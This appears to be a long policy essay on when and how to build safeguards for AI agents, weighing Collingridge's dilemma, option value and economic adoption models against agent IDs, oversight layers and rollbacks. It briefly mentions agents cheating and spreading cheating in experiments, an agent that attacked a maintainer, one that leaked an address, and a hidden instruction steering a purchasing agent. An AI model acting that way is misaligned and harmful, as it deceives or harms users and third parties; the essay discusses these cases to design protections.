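David Collingridge thought that predicting the effects of a new technology was hopeless. His answer to the dilemma named after him was to choose technologies whose faults people could find and fix. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition of a "corrigible" decision: if it turns out to be wrong, "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply", does little damage and costs little to put right.

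The web's trial of the encryption method SIKE fits this definition fairly well. Cryptographers found SIKE's flaw before anyone relied on it. Nobody had to predict that it would fail, because engineers could drop it without exposing traffic or changing the rest of the web.

Collingridge considered ease of correction equivalent to keeping future options open and to choosing systems that are easy to control. Genus and Stirling explain that by keeping options open he meant having several technologies available, and often preferring many small units to a few large ones, even if that is somewhat less efficient. For example, ten registries that issued compatible agent IDs would probably cost more to run than one. But if one issued IDs carelessly, websites could stop accepting its IDs and rely on the other nine.

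A system is easy to control if people can remedy mistakes quickly and cheaply. When nobody knows what a remedy would cost, Collingridge recommended options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they have to abandon them. He also wanted technologies to tolerate error, so that a wrong choice makes little difference. If an agent's owner sets its spending limit at $1,000 and later decides that $800 would have been better, the mistake has probably cost little and takes a minute to fix.

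Collingridge found the opposite qualities in high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. These projects take a long time to build, come in large units, require a lot of capital and depend on specialized infrastructure. Agent infrastructure is mostly software, which is usually quicker and cheaper to build. But a website that checks every order against an ID registry may become unable to trade without that registry.

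He also warned about self-fulfilling forecasts. Energy planners who feared shortages assumed high growth in demand and expanded supply to match. Consumers then used the extra energy, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Companies that expect one agent protocol to dominate could likewise make it dominant by building only for that protocol.

Flexibility costs money, and Croy argues that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could foresee that cars would pollute the air, so nobody could have budgeted to monitor the pollution. The mistakes that flexibility guards against may also turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy concludes that a sensible choice requires at least some prediction, which Collingridge had ruled out.

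The prediction can sometimes be very rough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ID registry can build its system around a single signature method or pay $2 million more for one that can switch methods. If the method failed, the fixed system would take three years and $30 million to repair, and fraud would cost $10 million a year in the meantime. The flexible system would take six months and $2 million to repair, with $5 million lost to fraud. The failure would therefore cost $60 million with the fixed system and $7 million with the flexible one.

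The extra $2 million is worth paying if the chance of failure is above about 4%. The registry doesn't need to know the exact chance, only whether it is higher than that. If flexibility cost an extra $20 million, the chance would have to be above 38%, and Croy's objection would be much more serious. Croy's own advice is more modest than Collingridge's: developers should make sure that some of the options they pursue are easy to correct, but not all of them need to be.

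Genus and Stirling point out two other gaps in Collingridge's approach. He wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them or how they could influence more powerful groups. Nobody could have known to consult Scott Shambaugh about the agent that later attacked him, although its designers could have consulted people who maintain open-source software. Collingridge also favored small steps, which may be too slow for urgent problems such as climate change. Small steps can add up to a large change, but Genus and Stirling accept that the tension between small steps and urgency remains. Agents could raise the same problem, since millions of people set up Muse accounts within weeks.

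### Risks that people have managed well and badly

Few technologies are completely new. Croy notes that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars in general. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) examines how much people knew about various risks and how much power they had to control them, and finds that Collingridge's dilemma is much less severe for some risks than for others.

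People have done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, and most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation are of this kind. A factory may use a novel process, but if it emits a known pollutant, regulators already understand the damage and how to limit it. As Parson writes, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Regulation still tended to come late. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. Such delays are tolerable only if the damage is gradual and reversible.

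Aviation and nuclear power succeeded differently. Their serious accidents are rare and their systems complex, so the risks are hard to calculate. Engineers instead built in several layers of protection so that a single failure would not become a disaster. This was possible because skilled organizations ran a fairly small number of facilities or used standard designs, and nearly everyone agreed that strict safety was necessary.

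Calling nuclear power a success is controversial. Parson cites estimates that the Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal power caused about 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Collingridge, by contrast, saw nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma. Both views can be right, because a technology can be fairly safe to run and still very expensive to redesign or abandon. Parson acknowledges that nuclear waste and the diversion of material into weapons remain serious problems, and that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters.

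Parson's other successes, which he presents more cautiously, involve risks from scientific research. Some experts feared that early genetic engineering could release dangerous organisms, or that new particle colliders could destroy the Earth. They knew very little about these risks, but funding agencies and a small community of researchers could control the work. Biologists paused their experiments while they assessed the danger, then continued under stricter laboratory rules. Neither genetic engineering nor the colliders caused a catastrophe, though Parson admits this may have been luck.

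Three other kinds of risk have been much harder to manage:

- **Newly discovered causes of harm.** Chlorofluorocarbons were already in wide use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists need time to test a claim like this, and companies that would lose money have a reason to dispute it.
- **Harms that depend on how people respond.** When cars use less fuel, people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving.
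- **Technologies that are hard to define.** Parson's examples include artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. Each name covers many activities with different risks, so a rule may restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones.

Parson expects a newly discovered cause of harm to predict trouble better than a new technology does. This is encouraging, because fraud and impersonation by agents mostly work in familiar ways. The researcher who took over the agent Ash copied its owner's display name, a trick that also works on people. Banks and websites already protect people from such tricks with secret keys, spending limits and refunds. Agents may make fraud faster and cheaper, but people don't need much foresight to start adapting these defenses.

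The effects of many agents interacting are much less familiar. One example is the cheating that spread between teammates in Vaid's experiments. Researchers noticed this while agent teams were still fairly new, so they may have more time than the chemists who studied the ozone layer. But they do not know how often cheating spreads this way in ordinary work, or which remedy would be reliable.

Some harms from agents also depend on how people respond to them, for instance when users approve every request without reading it. "AI agent" is also hard to define. Lawmakers who wanted every agent to carry an ID would have to decide whether a chatbot that can search the web counts as one, and developers might redesign their products to fall outside the definition. A rule that someone must confirm any payment above $1,000, whether a person or a program sends it, would largely avoid this problem.

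Aviation's approach could work for agents where a few capable organizations control what happens, as banks do with payments. It would work less well for an agent like MJ Rathbun, which an anonymous operator ran independently. Aviation also benefits from years of experience with standard designs. Companies release new AI models every few months, so experience with one may be a poor guide to the next.

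### Preparing without predicting

Governments have long tried to assess technologies before adopting them. Parson thinks formal assessments have rarely helped people make better decisions in advance, and that many have become largely procedural. Another approach, anticipatory governance, avoids prediction. David Guston and colleagues at Arizona State University developed it to manage new technologies, initially nanotechnology, "while such management is still possible".

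*The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) sets out three main activities. Researchers describe several plausible futures instead of forecasting one, members of the public discuss what they would want, and social scientists work alongside engineers. Guston thinks these activities work best together. For example, people need futures to discuss, and engineers need to know what the public values.

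The evidence that this changes anything is modest. Guston's center held three scenario workshops, including one with a laboratory that was developing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear. Guston reports that this workshop led the researchers there to change their focus. In a related project, doctoral students joined laboratories and discussed the social effects of the research with the scientists, and Guston says some of the scientists changed how they worked. An earlier study of this kind lasted 33 months. A project report from CSPO, a science policy consortium at the university, describes that study's results as "preliminary evidence" that laboratories can consider social effects without harming their research.

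These are the center's and its partners' accounts of their own work. They describe changes in what researchers thought and did, but they do not show that the resulting technologies caused less harm. A later European project tried to bring similar ideas into research policy in Lombardy, Brussels and Catalonia. A book about it, *Translations of Responsibility*, describes "ambiguous outcomes".

Another difficulty is asking the public about a technology it has barely heard of. In 2008 the Arizona center organized discussions of nanotechnology and human enhancement in six places across the United States. Guston considers these discussions proof that ordinary people can make discerning judgments about an emerging technology. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) responds to critics who doubted this because most people knew almost nothing about nanotechnology. Their objection is weaker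 for agents, which millions of people have already tried.

Even thorough preparation leaves surprises. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) adds that it can draw attention to exciting but unlikely dangers, such as "grey goo", an imagined disaster in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed everything on the planet. According to *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, Collingridge expected little from anticipation because it requires unbiased experts, and he thought there were none.

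Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and make changes. For example, a marketplace could let agents buy from a few hundred volunteer sellers before opening the service to everyone. He regards any new technology as an experiment on society, which raises the question of consent. Sellers can consent by volunteering, but nobody can identify in advance everyone else an agent might harm. If everybody affected had to agree, one person could block something that would benefit millions.

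### Scenarios, small incidents and triggers

*Researching the future*, a study of human genome editing, notes that militaries, companies and governments have long used scenarios to plan for uncertain conditions. Planners working on AI agents could imagine one future in which a few large companies run most agents, and another in which most agents run on people's own computers. Monitoring by AI companies would help in the first future but would miss most agents in the second. Asking a person to confirm large payments would help in both. A protection that helps in very different futures is a safer choice, although the real future may resemble none of them.

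Small incidents are evidence of what is already going wrong. Parson notes that aviation carefully tracks failures that kill nobody, and that fatal accidents have long been falling. Better aircraft and training probably contributed too, so the decline does not show how much the tracking helped. Chan and colleagues found in 2025 that existing AI reporting programs collected information only from people, although agents may encounter many incidents that people miss.

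A small incident is most informative when a serious one could happen in the same way. Matt Robb's visitor only wanted a keyboard, but the same failure could have given his address to somebody dangerous. Small incidents may give less warning of problems that appear only when thousands of agents interact. Researchers can look for those problems by putting many agents in a closed environment, as Vaid did, where they can stop the experiment if it goes badly.

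A trigger is an agreement to act once a measurable condition is met. For example, marketplaces could agree to require agent IDs once agents place a certain share of orders. Marketplaces may find this easier to accept before they know who will lose from it. The trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose marketplaces want a working ID system by the time agents place 20% of orders, and the system will take two years to build and roll out. Work has to begin when the agents' share reaches 5% if that share doubles every year, or 1.25% if it doubles every six months.

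Such a small share may be hard to measure, particularly if some agents pose as people. Companies may also ignore the agreement when the time comes. Parson suggests that governments adopt some controls early, while they know little, and keep the power to tighten or loosen them later. He would give technical agencies more authority to do this, but accepts that it would take some power from elected bodies.

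### Sorting five pieces of infrastructure

Chan and colleagues take "no explicit stance" on which infrastructure to build first, but they offer some considerations. The table below combines these with three tests: whether people understand the cause of the harm, whether the infrastructure helps when few people adopt it, and how much more it would cost to add later. Entries marked (J) are judgments, and the rest follow from remarks by Chan and colleagues.

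| Infrastructure | Is the cause of the harm known? | Does it help when few adopt it? | How much more would it cost later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight layers | Mostly: agents do things their users did not want (J) | Yes | A little more (J) |
| Rollbacks | Mostly: mistakes and fraud (J) | Yes | Somewhat more (J) |
| Commitment devices | Partly: broken promises are familiar, but complex deals between agents are not (J) | Yes, for the parties to a deal (J) | A little more (J) |
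| Agent channels | Partly: computer worms are familiar, but cheating that spreads between agents is less so (J) | Not much | Possibly much more, because agents may soon not need them |
| Agent IDs | Partly: impersonation is familiar, but agents that split and merge are not (J) | No | Much more (J) |

The judgments about how hard each piece would be to add later depend mainly on how many separate organizations would have to change together. A company can add an oversight layer to its own agent at any time, though users used to an agent that never asks for approval may dislike the change. Oversight layers are the easiest of the five to justify building now, because they address a known problem and help their users immediately.

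Rollbacks are nearly as easy to justify, but the "yes" in the table needs a qualification. An agent's owner can restore deleted files alone, while reversing a purchase requires the cooperation of a seller or a bank. Developers could therefore start with files and other records that the owner controls. Reversing purchases may become harder to arrange later if sellers build their businesses assuming that agents' orders are final.

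Commitment devices can probably wait longest, because Chan and colleagues expect them to be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. Agents have improved considerably since that 2025 paper, so the wait may be short. For simple deals, agents can use existing escrow services.

Agent channels are harder to judge because nobody knows how soon agents will stop needing them. A website can test a channel now and close it if few agents use it, so the test is a fairly corrigible decision in Collingridge's sense.

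Two of the tests conflict for agent IDs. IDs do little good until many organizations recognize them, and for the same reason they get harder to add later. By contrast, if a protection works on its own, a company can usually add it at almost any time. People who always build whatever helps soonest will therefore tend to leave the hardest work until last. Chan and colleagues suggest that groups with very limited resources might concentrate on infrastructure that doesn't need wide adoption. This is sensible for a small firm, but no one would start on IDs if every organization did the same.

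IDs are also worth working on before all the harms are clear. Chan and colleagues think oversight layers and rollbacks are most useful when people misuse agents or agents act against their users' wishes, while commitment devices mainly help agents cooperate. IDs could help with both kinds of problem, so their value depends less on predicting which one will matter most.

Designers of agent IDs could first agree on a place for an identifier in agents' messages, a way to switch signature methods and a way to cancel stolen IDs, because many organizations would otherwise have to change these parts together later. They could leave open what other information an ID contains and which agents need one, and use triggers to decide when to require IDs for particular activities, such as large purchases.

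## Is it better to build now or to wait?

Building early makes sense when a protection is likely to fit the eventual problem, or would be easy to replace if it doesn't. Otherwise waiting can be better, even if you expect AI agents to do serious harm. Much of the public argument is instead about whether governments should hold AI back until they know more. That is a slightly different question, because someone can consistently want agent IDs now and oppose any limit on agents.

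### The case for waiting

*Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default. Anyone who wants to restrict one in advance should first have to show convincingly that it will do serious harm, and society can deal with other problems as they appear. Thierer's main reason is that rules designed to prevent the worst outcomes also prevent the best ones. In 2013, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test. Thierer also thinks people learn mostly by trial and error, and usually adapt to new technologies better than critics expect.

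Some evidence suggests that even the prospect of a rule can discourage invention. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when makers faced the possibility of greater legal liability.

Early rules can also block protections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. The government also proposed that encryption products include a way for it to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and later government decisions undid these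 restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking. Early protections can also fail, as SET and P3P did.

Thierer accepts that precaution may make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He also distinguishes government rules from precautions that businesses and families choose for themselves, which he thinks are often wise. His argument therefore counts against a law requiring every marketplace to use one kind of agent ID, but hardly at all against a marketplace's decision to check with sellers before an agent gives out their address.

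His list of exceptions is too narrow for the problem Collingridge described. By the time a harm is both highly probable and immediate, people may already depend on the technology that causes it. An improbable harm can also be worth preventing if it is large enough. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million, which would justify spending a good deal on protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different case, which they call "AI as normal technology". They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity did, but slowly. Their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages: developers improve what AI can do, companies turn this into products, users learn to work with the products, and organizations and laws change to make full use of them. Better AI speeds up only part of this process. American air traffic control, for example,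 still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. In a slide presentation, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan estimates that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

If this is right, institutions have time to watch what happens and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can predict the social effects of AI well enough to prepare for particular ones. In September 2025 they noted that the widely expected use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized, while most observers had not expected chatbots to feed some users' delusions. Someone who built protections early might have guarded against the wrong harm.

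### Is AI spreading slowly?

People sign up for AI products quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, as Gans notes, and millions of people set up Muse accounts within weeks. Some businesses, such as Honeycomb, already see heavy use by agents, but Honeycomb's customers are engineers, who probably adopt agents sooner than most people.

The effects on the wider economy have been much smaller. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the journalist Derek Thompson that AI has affected the labor market slowly. Thompson pointed out that economic growth had been about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

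Slow adoption can also end abruptly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that hardly anyone used "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, for nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically, because nobody had to reorganize a company or learn a new skill. By changing a default setting, a supplier can get millions of people to use a technology within a day, when this might otherwise take years.

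The claim of slow spread thus holds up fairly well for the reorganization of work, but less well for agents that run errands for individuals. Agent infrastructure is mostly meant for these personal agents. They can give a stranger somebody's address, as Muse did, even if agents have not transformed the economy.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against deliberate misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use AI without the gradual changes a hospital or bank would need to make. They therefore want governments to invest now in what they call resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include testing the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids, paying experts to report security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic biological material. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan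 oppose "extraordinary" restrictions on what AI companies can release, but their argument supports building many protections early.

A legal scholar's review in the online journal Jotwell notes that the argument also does not apply to laws against harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the argument's premise. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. This is a fair point, because a slow start is weak evidence about what comes later, but it does not show which protections would help.

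### The case for acting early

Some protections can't be added later. Gans gives the example of AI that produces convincing fake photographs and documents from the past. A library could defend the historical record by registering its genuine documents now, with timestamps that nobody can alter. If someone later produced a "newly discovered" photograph supposedly taken before 2024, the missing timestamp would be a reason to distrust it. A library that started in 2035 could not prove that its documents were older than the fakes. Similarly, investigators can't recover a log of an agent's actions if nobody kept one at the time.

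Other protections remain possible later but take more work to add. A three-year delay leaves eight times as many agents to update if their number doubles every year, and 64 times as many if it doubles every six months. Updates to a common software kit could reach many agents at once, so the work might not grow as fast as the number of agents.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers what would happen if AI progress began to accelerate itself, which might fit several generations of progress into a short period. Faster change could make adjusting more costly, as some economists think happened when Chinese imports rapidly displaced American manufacturing jobs. Laws, regulators and infrastructure might also fall behind. This weakens the assumption that people can wait for a problem and then solve it at their usual pace.

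Even a policy of waiting may need some infrastructure. In a later working paper, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm after it happens often works better than restricting them in advance. Liability lets people experiment while still giving them a reason to be careful. But a victim has to know whom to sue, and Scott Shambaugh did not know. Some form of identity binding would therefore make it safer to put off other rules.

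### Option value

Both sides can appeal to option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until you know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed it for the development of natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that floods a valley to build a dam cannot get the valley back, but if it leaves the valley alone, it can still build the dam later. Arrow and Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more, they should demand a higher return from the irreversible choice, even if they do not mind taking risks.

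Suppose a dam would be worth 10. The valley, if preserved, has an even chance of being worth 16 or nothing, so it is worth 8 on average. A government that had to make a final decision today would build the dam. But suppose a survey next year will reveal what the valley is worth. If the government waits, half the time it will preserve a valley worth 16, and half the time it will build a dam worth 10, for an average of 13. The option to decide later is worth 3, so waiting is better unless the delay reduces the average by more than that.

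With AI agents, both building now and waiting can be hard to undo. If a government requires every agent and website to use one ID standard, replacing it later may be very difficult, which is a reason to wait. But if millions of agents spread without any place in their messages for an identifier, adding one later may be difficult too, which is a reason to act now. Option value favors whichever choice is easier to undo, such as agreeing at first only on a place for an identifier.

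Waiting also has option value only if decision-makers learn something useful in the meantime. In the dam example, a government that waited a year without commissioning the survey would gain nothing. Similarly, if people put off a decision about agent IDs without anyone testing designs and recording incidents, they will face the same choice later with more agents to update.

### Models of learning about a dangerous technology

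Economists have recently studied how fast society should adopt a technology while still learning about its dangers. In their models, waiting means delaying the technology rather than the protection against it. Protection still matters because it can make adoption easier to reverse.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". Some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after discovering that students learn less with them. People learn about the danger simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

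In this model, a sector should switch when

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the probability that the technology will cause a disaster at some point, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is coming, and η is the probability that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman's main example starts with μ at 20%, λ at 5% and η at 50%. Their product is a 0.5% chance per year that such a sector will get stuck with a disaster.

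That chance is small, but the loss would be permanent and would grow as the technology improved. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the yearly damage would be one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology. The sectors with the least potential for damage should switch first. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, the new one should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

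In this model, people should adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. Faster improvement also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so giving up a few early years matters less. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser disasters, and they advise interpreting their conclusions with caution. The answer is also very sensitive to η. If good records, backups and rollbacks meant that only 10% of sectors would get stuck, instead of 50%, and the other numbers stayed the same, full adoption would take about 22 years instead of 43 in the slower case, and about 34 instead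 of 59 in the faster one. Infrastructure that makes mistakes reversible could therefore let people use a risky technology sooner, which Thierer would presumably welcome.

Gans questions the assumption that people learn about a technology's dangers just by waiting, since some harms may appear only when people use it. In his two-period model, the more people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

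Suppose full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 10 per period, but there is a 60% chance that AI is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 20 per period. The expected result in the first period is 10 − 12, a loss of 2. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, people stop using it. If not, they gain another 10 in the next period, which is worth 4 on average because the chance is 40%. Trying AI therefore has an expected gain of 2, even though it will probably turn out to be harmful.

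If people cannot stop using AI, they would suffer a net loss of 10 in the second period whenever it proved harmful. This subtracts 6 on average and turns the expected gain of 2 into a loss of 4, so with these numbers it is best not to adopt AI at all. But if the chance of harm were 52%, the best choice would be to adopt about 46% of the possible uses at first. This has an expected gain of about 0.7, while full adoption has an expected loss of 0.8. Limited use has a downside, but it could reveal whether wider use is safe.

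Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers discover harms without wide adoption. Lab learning gives no reason to adopt AI faster, and it can be a reason to delay if adoption is irreversible. Gans thinks laboratories work best when their conditions resemble real ones, and less well when harms depend on how people respond. Vaid's experiments on cheating are an example of lab learning with agents, while Robb's case revealed a problem with a product that people were already using.

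*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and both scaling it up and letting time pass reveal more about its dangers. The company may care too little about harm to others, or stand to gain too much if things go well. It knows at least as much as the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume the company can never scale the technology back down.

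Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator should set an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period, and revise it as evidence arrives. The cap stops a reckless company from going too fast. A company that chooses to stay below the cap may have private information about a danger, or may want to keep the option of staying small in case bad news arrives, and society also benefits from its caution. The regulator therefore doesn't need to find out what the company knows. They prove that this policy guarantees the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows or wants, within their assumptions. Under slightly stricter conditions, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), instead recommended a fixed tax on risky research together with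 a strict limit on experiments.

A speed limit on agents might let them make 1% of a bank's payments for six months, then 5% if fraud stayed low. But the assumption of irreversibility fits this case poorly, because a bank can usually withdraw an agent's permission to make payments, so Gans's argument for learning through use is stronger here. Irreversibility is a better assumption for a protocol that thousands of firms use, or for personal information that agents have already shared.

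A slower pace also gives people time to build protections. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if the technology can become safer over time, for example through safety research or new laws, and if harms are harder to fix at a larger scale. They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. In June 2026, they thought AI might still be some way from needing such a policy.

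None of these models includes the possibility of building the wrong protection, which is the main risk of building infrastructure early.

### Comparing the costs

As an illustration, suppose a protection would cost 10 to build now. If people wait, there is a 50% chance they will need to retrofit it later, at a cost of 100 including the harm done in the meantime. The early design has only a 40% chance of fitting the eventual problem, and if it does not fit, people may still need the retrofit.

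Waiting has an expected cost of 50, because there is a 50% chance that people will need the protection and have to retrofit it at a cost of 100. Building now costs 10, plus the same retrofit if people need the protection and the early design does not fit. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, which adds 30 to the expected cost. The total is 40, so building now is better even though the design will probably be wrong.

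But this calculation leaves out any harm that a bad design would do. Suppose it would also lock people into a bad standard, at an extra cost of 30. This has a 60% chance of happening, so it adds 18 to the expected cost, which makes waiting the better choice. A design that is easy to replace might cost 12 instead of 10 but reduce the extra cost of a bad design from 30 to 5.

| Choice | Cost now | Expected cost of retrofit | Expected penalty for a bad fit | Total |
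|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Build now, with no penalty for a bad fit | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Build a rigid standard now | 10 | 30 | 18 | 58 |
| Build a replaceable design now | 12 | 30 | 3 | 45 |

The choice between building a rigid standard now and waiting depends most on how likely the design is to fit. The two options would cost the same if the chance of a good fit rose from 40% to 50%. Otherwise, the chance of needing the protection would have to rise from 50% to 70%, the cost of a retrofit rise from 100 to 140, or the cost of building the standard fall by 80%, from 10 to 2.

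Building a replaceable design is better than waiting under a much wider range of assumptions. The design needs only a 31% chance of fitting or, if that chance stays at 40%, a 37.5% chance that people will need the protection. People who disagree about how dangerous agents are could therefore still agree to build it, though someone who put the chance of needing it at 20% would reasonably prefer to wait.

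Running a trial is an option between building now and waiting for harm. Suppose a trial costs 2 and teaches designers enough to raise the chance of a good fit from 40% to 60%. Including the trial, the expected cost of a replaceable design falls from 45 to 36, so the trial is worthwhile if the delay it causes costs less than 9. The expected cost of a rigid standard falls from 58 to 44, so a trial is better than building the standard immediately if the delay costs less than 14. But if the delay costs more than 6, waiting for harm has a lower expected cost than the rigid standard, even with a trial.

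These numbers will differ between protections. Oversight layers have a high chance of a good fit and a low penalty for a bad one. A compulsory ID system for all agents would have a lower chance of fitting and a much higher penalty, but it would also cost more to add late. The case for a trial is therefore particularly strong for IDs, unless agents are spreading so fast that the losses from delay outweigh the savings from the trial.

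## Who would build it and pay for it before it is essential?

Companies that sell AI agents will probably build the protections that customers want in place before they let an agent spend money. They have much less reason to pay for protections that mainly help strangers, or that work only if competitors adopt them too. Governments have begun to fund research and coordinate standards, but current laws mostly regulate the companies that develop AI models and do not create shared systems for agents.

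### Why the market may build too little

A company that makes its agents traceable gets little of the benefit, and at first few websites can read the agents' IDs. Also, some harm arises only when two firms' systems interact, so neither firm treats it as its own problem.

In Zittrain's example from around 2010, two Amazon sellers offered the same used book and apparently used simple pricing rules. One kept its price 1% below the other's, while the other stayed about 30% higher, probably because it did not own a copy and planned to buy the cheaper one if anybody ordered. Each rule was sensible on its own, but together they raised prices by about 29% a day, enough to take a $20 book past $2 million in a month and a half. Neither seller would have found the fault by testing its own rule. Amazon could at least see both prices, but when agents deal directly with each other on the open web, there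 may be nobody who can see both sides.

Some indirect evidence suggests that agent developers neglect safety. *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an index of 67 agents compiled by researchers from MIT, Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere. Fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Some may have done this work without publishing it, and the figures predate most of today's agents.

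### What firms will build anyway

Payment authorization is the clearest case of a protection that firms have their own reasons to build. Shoppers will not hand their cards to an agent that might spend without limit, and card companies earn fees only if people buy. In April 2025, Mastercard and Visa each announced a system that gives an agent a substitute card number that can be restricted or canceled. That September, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol with the support of more than 60 organizations, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol to let people buy from shops inside ChatGPT. In January 2026, Google and several retailers, including Walmart, added a protocol for the whole purchase, from finding a product to support after the sale.

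Google's payment protocol relies on signed records called mandates. If the user is present, they sign a mandate that lists the exact goods and price. If they will be away, they sign one in advance that sets conditions, such as a maximum price. In the earlier dental clinic example, a mandate for up to $1,000 of printer paper would have given the supplier or the bank grounds to refuse a $6,000 order for receipt paper. But if the mandate had said "paper" instead of "printer paper", a hidden instruction to buy $900 of the wrong kind might still have worked.

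Five schemes in nine months is good evidence that firms will build this kind of protection without a legal requirement. It also means shops may have to support several overlapping systems. The schemes protect only purchases, so they would not have stopped Muse from giving Matt Robb's address to a stranger.

Card networks can also decide who pays for fraud. From October 2015, American card networks made shops without chip readers bear the cost of most counterfeit-card fraud. Visa reported that by late 2018 this fraud had fallen by about three quarters at shops that had installed chip readers. Criminals turned more to online fraud, which chips do not prevent. The networks could similarly make a shop bear the loss if it accepts an agent's payment without a valid mandate, and they would not need a new law to do so.

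Companies are also building tools to control their own agents. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that manages an agent's identity, authority and access, with optional hardware monitoring. Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, so it gains if businesses trust agents enough to use more of them.

Chan and colleagues expect strong demand for oversight layers because these layers make agents more usable, but they doubt that the market will supply as much oversight as society needs. They point out that social media would be more usable if people could choose to see fewer sensational posts, yet the major platforms have not offered this option, which might reduce their advertising income.

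Firms have weaker reasons to provide rollbacks or incident reports. Many sellers would resist rollbacks, and incident reports may damage the reputation of the company whose agent failed. US law already lets people dispute fraudulent credit card charges, even if the seller objects. Chan and colleagues think governments may have to intervene similarly for agents.

### Public research money

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending nearly £50 million on systems that let agents deal with one another securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes the program, which pays for open-source tools, basic research and a testing ground called the Arena. Because the tools are open source, nobody has to charge users to recover their cost, and competing firms can adopt the same ones.

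In the Arena, agents will run small organizations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organizations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The Arena could reveal problems between agents that tests of a single agent would miss. ARIA expects to open the Arena in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists a budget of up to £10 million over up to three years for designing and building the Arena. It also lists funding of £100,000 to £3 million for teams working on tools or research, for projects of three to 18 months with possible renewal.

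ARIA measures progress on a nine-level scale of technological readiness. It expected the technology to start between levels 3 and 5, roughly from a laboratory demonstration to a test in realistic conditions, and is aiming for level 7, a prototype that works in real use. If a tool succeeds, somebody would still have to persuade companies to adopt it and then maintain it for many years, which an 18-month grant does not cover.

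### Standards and government purchasing

In the United States, NIST is coordinating work on agents but is not building a shared system for them. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises research on agent identity and voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards. The National Science Foundation funds security work on open-source software, including agent protocols.

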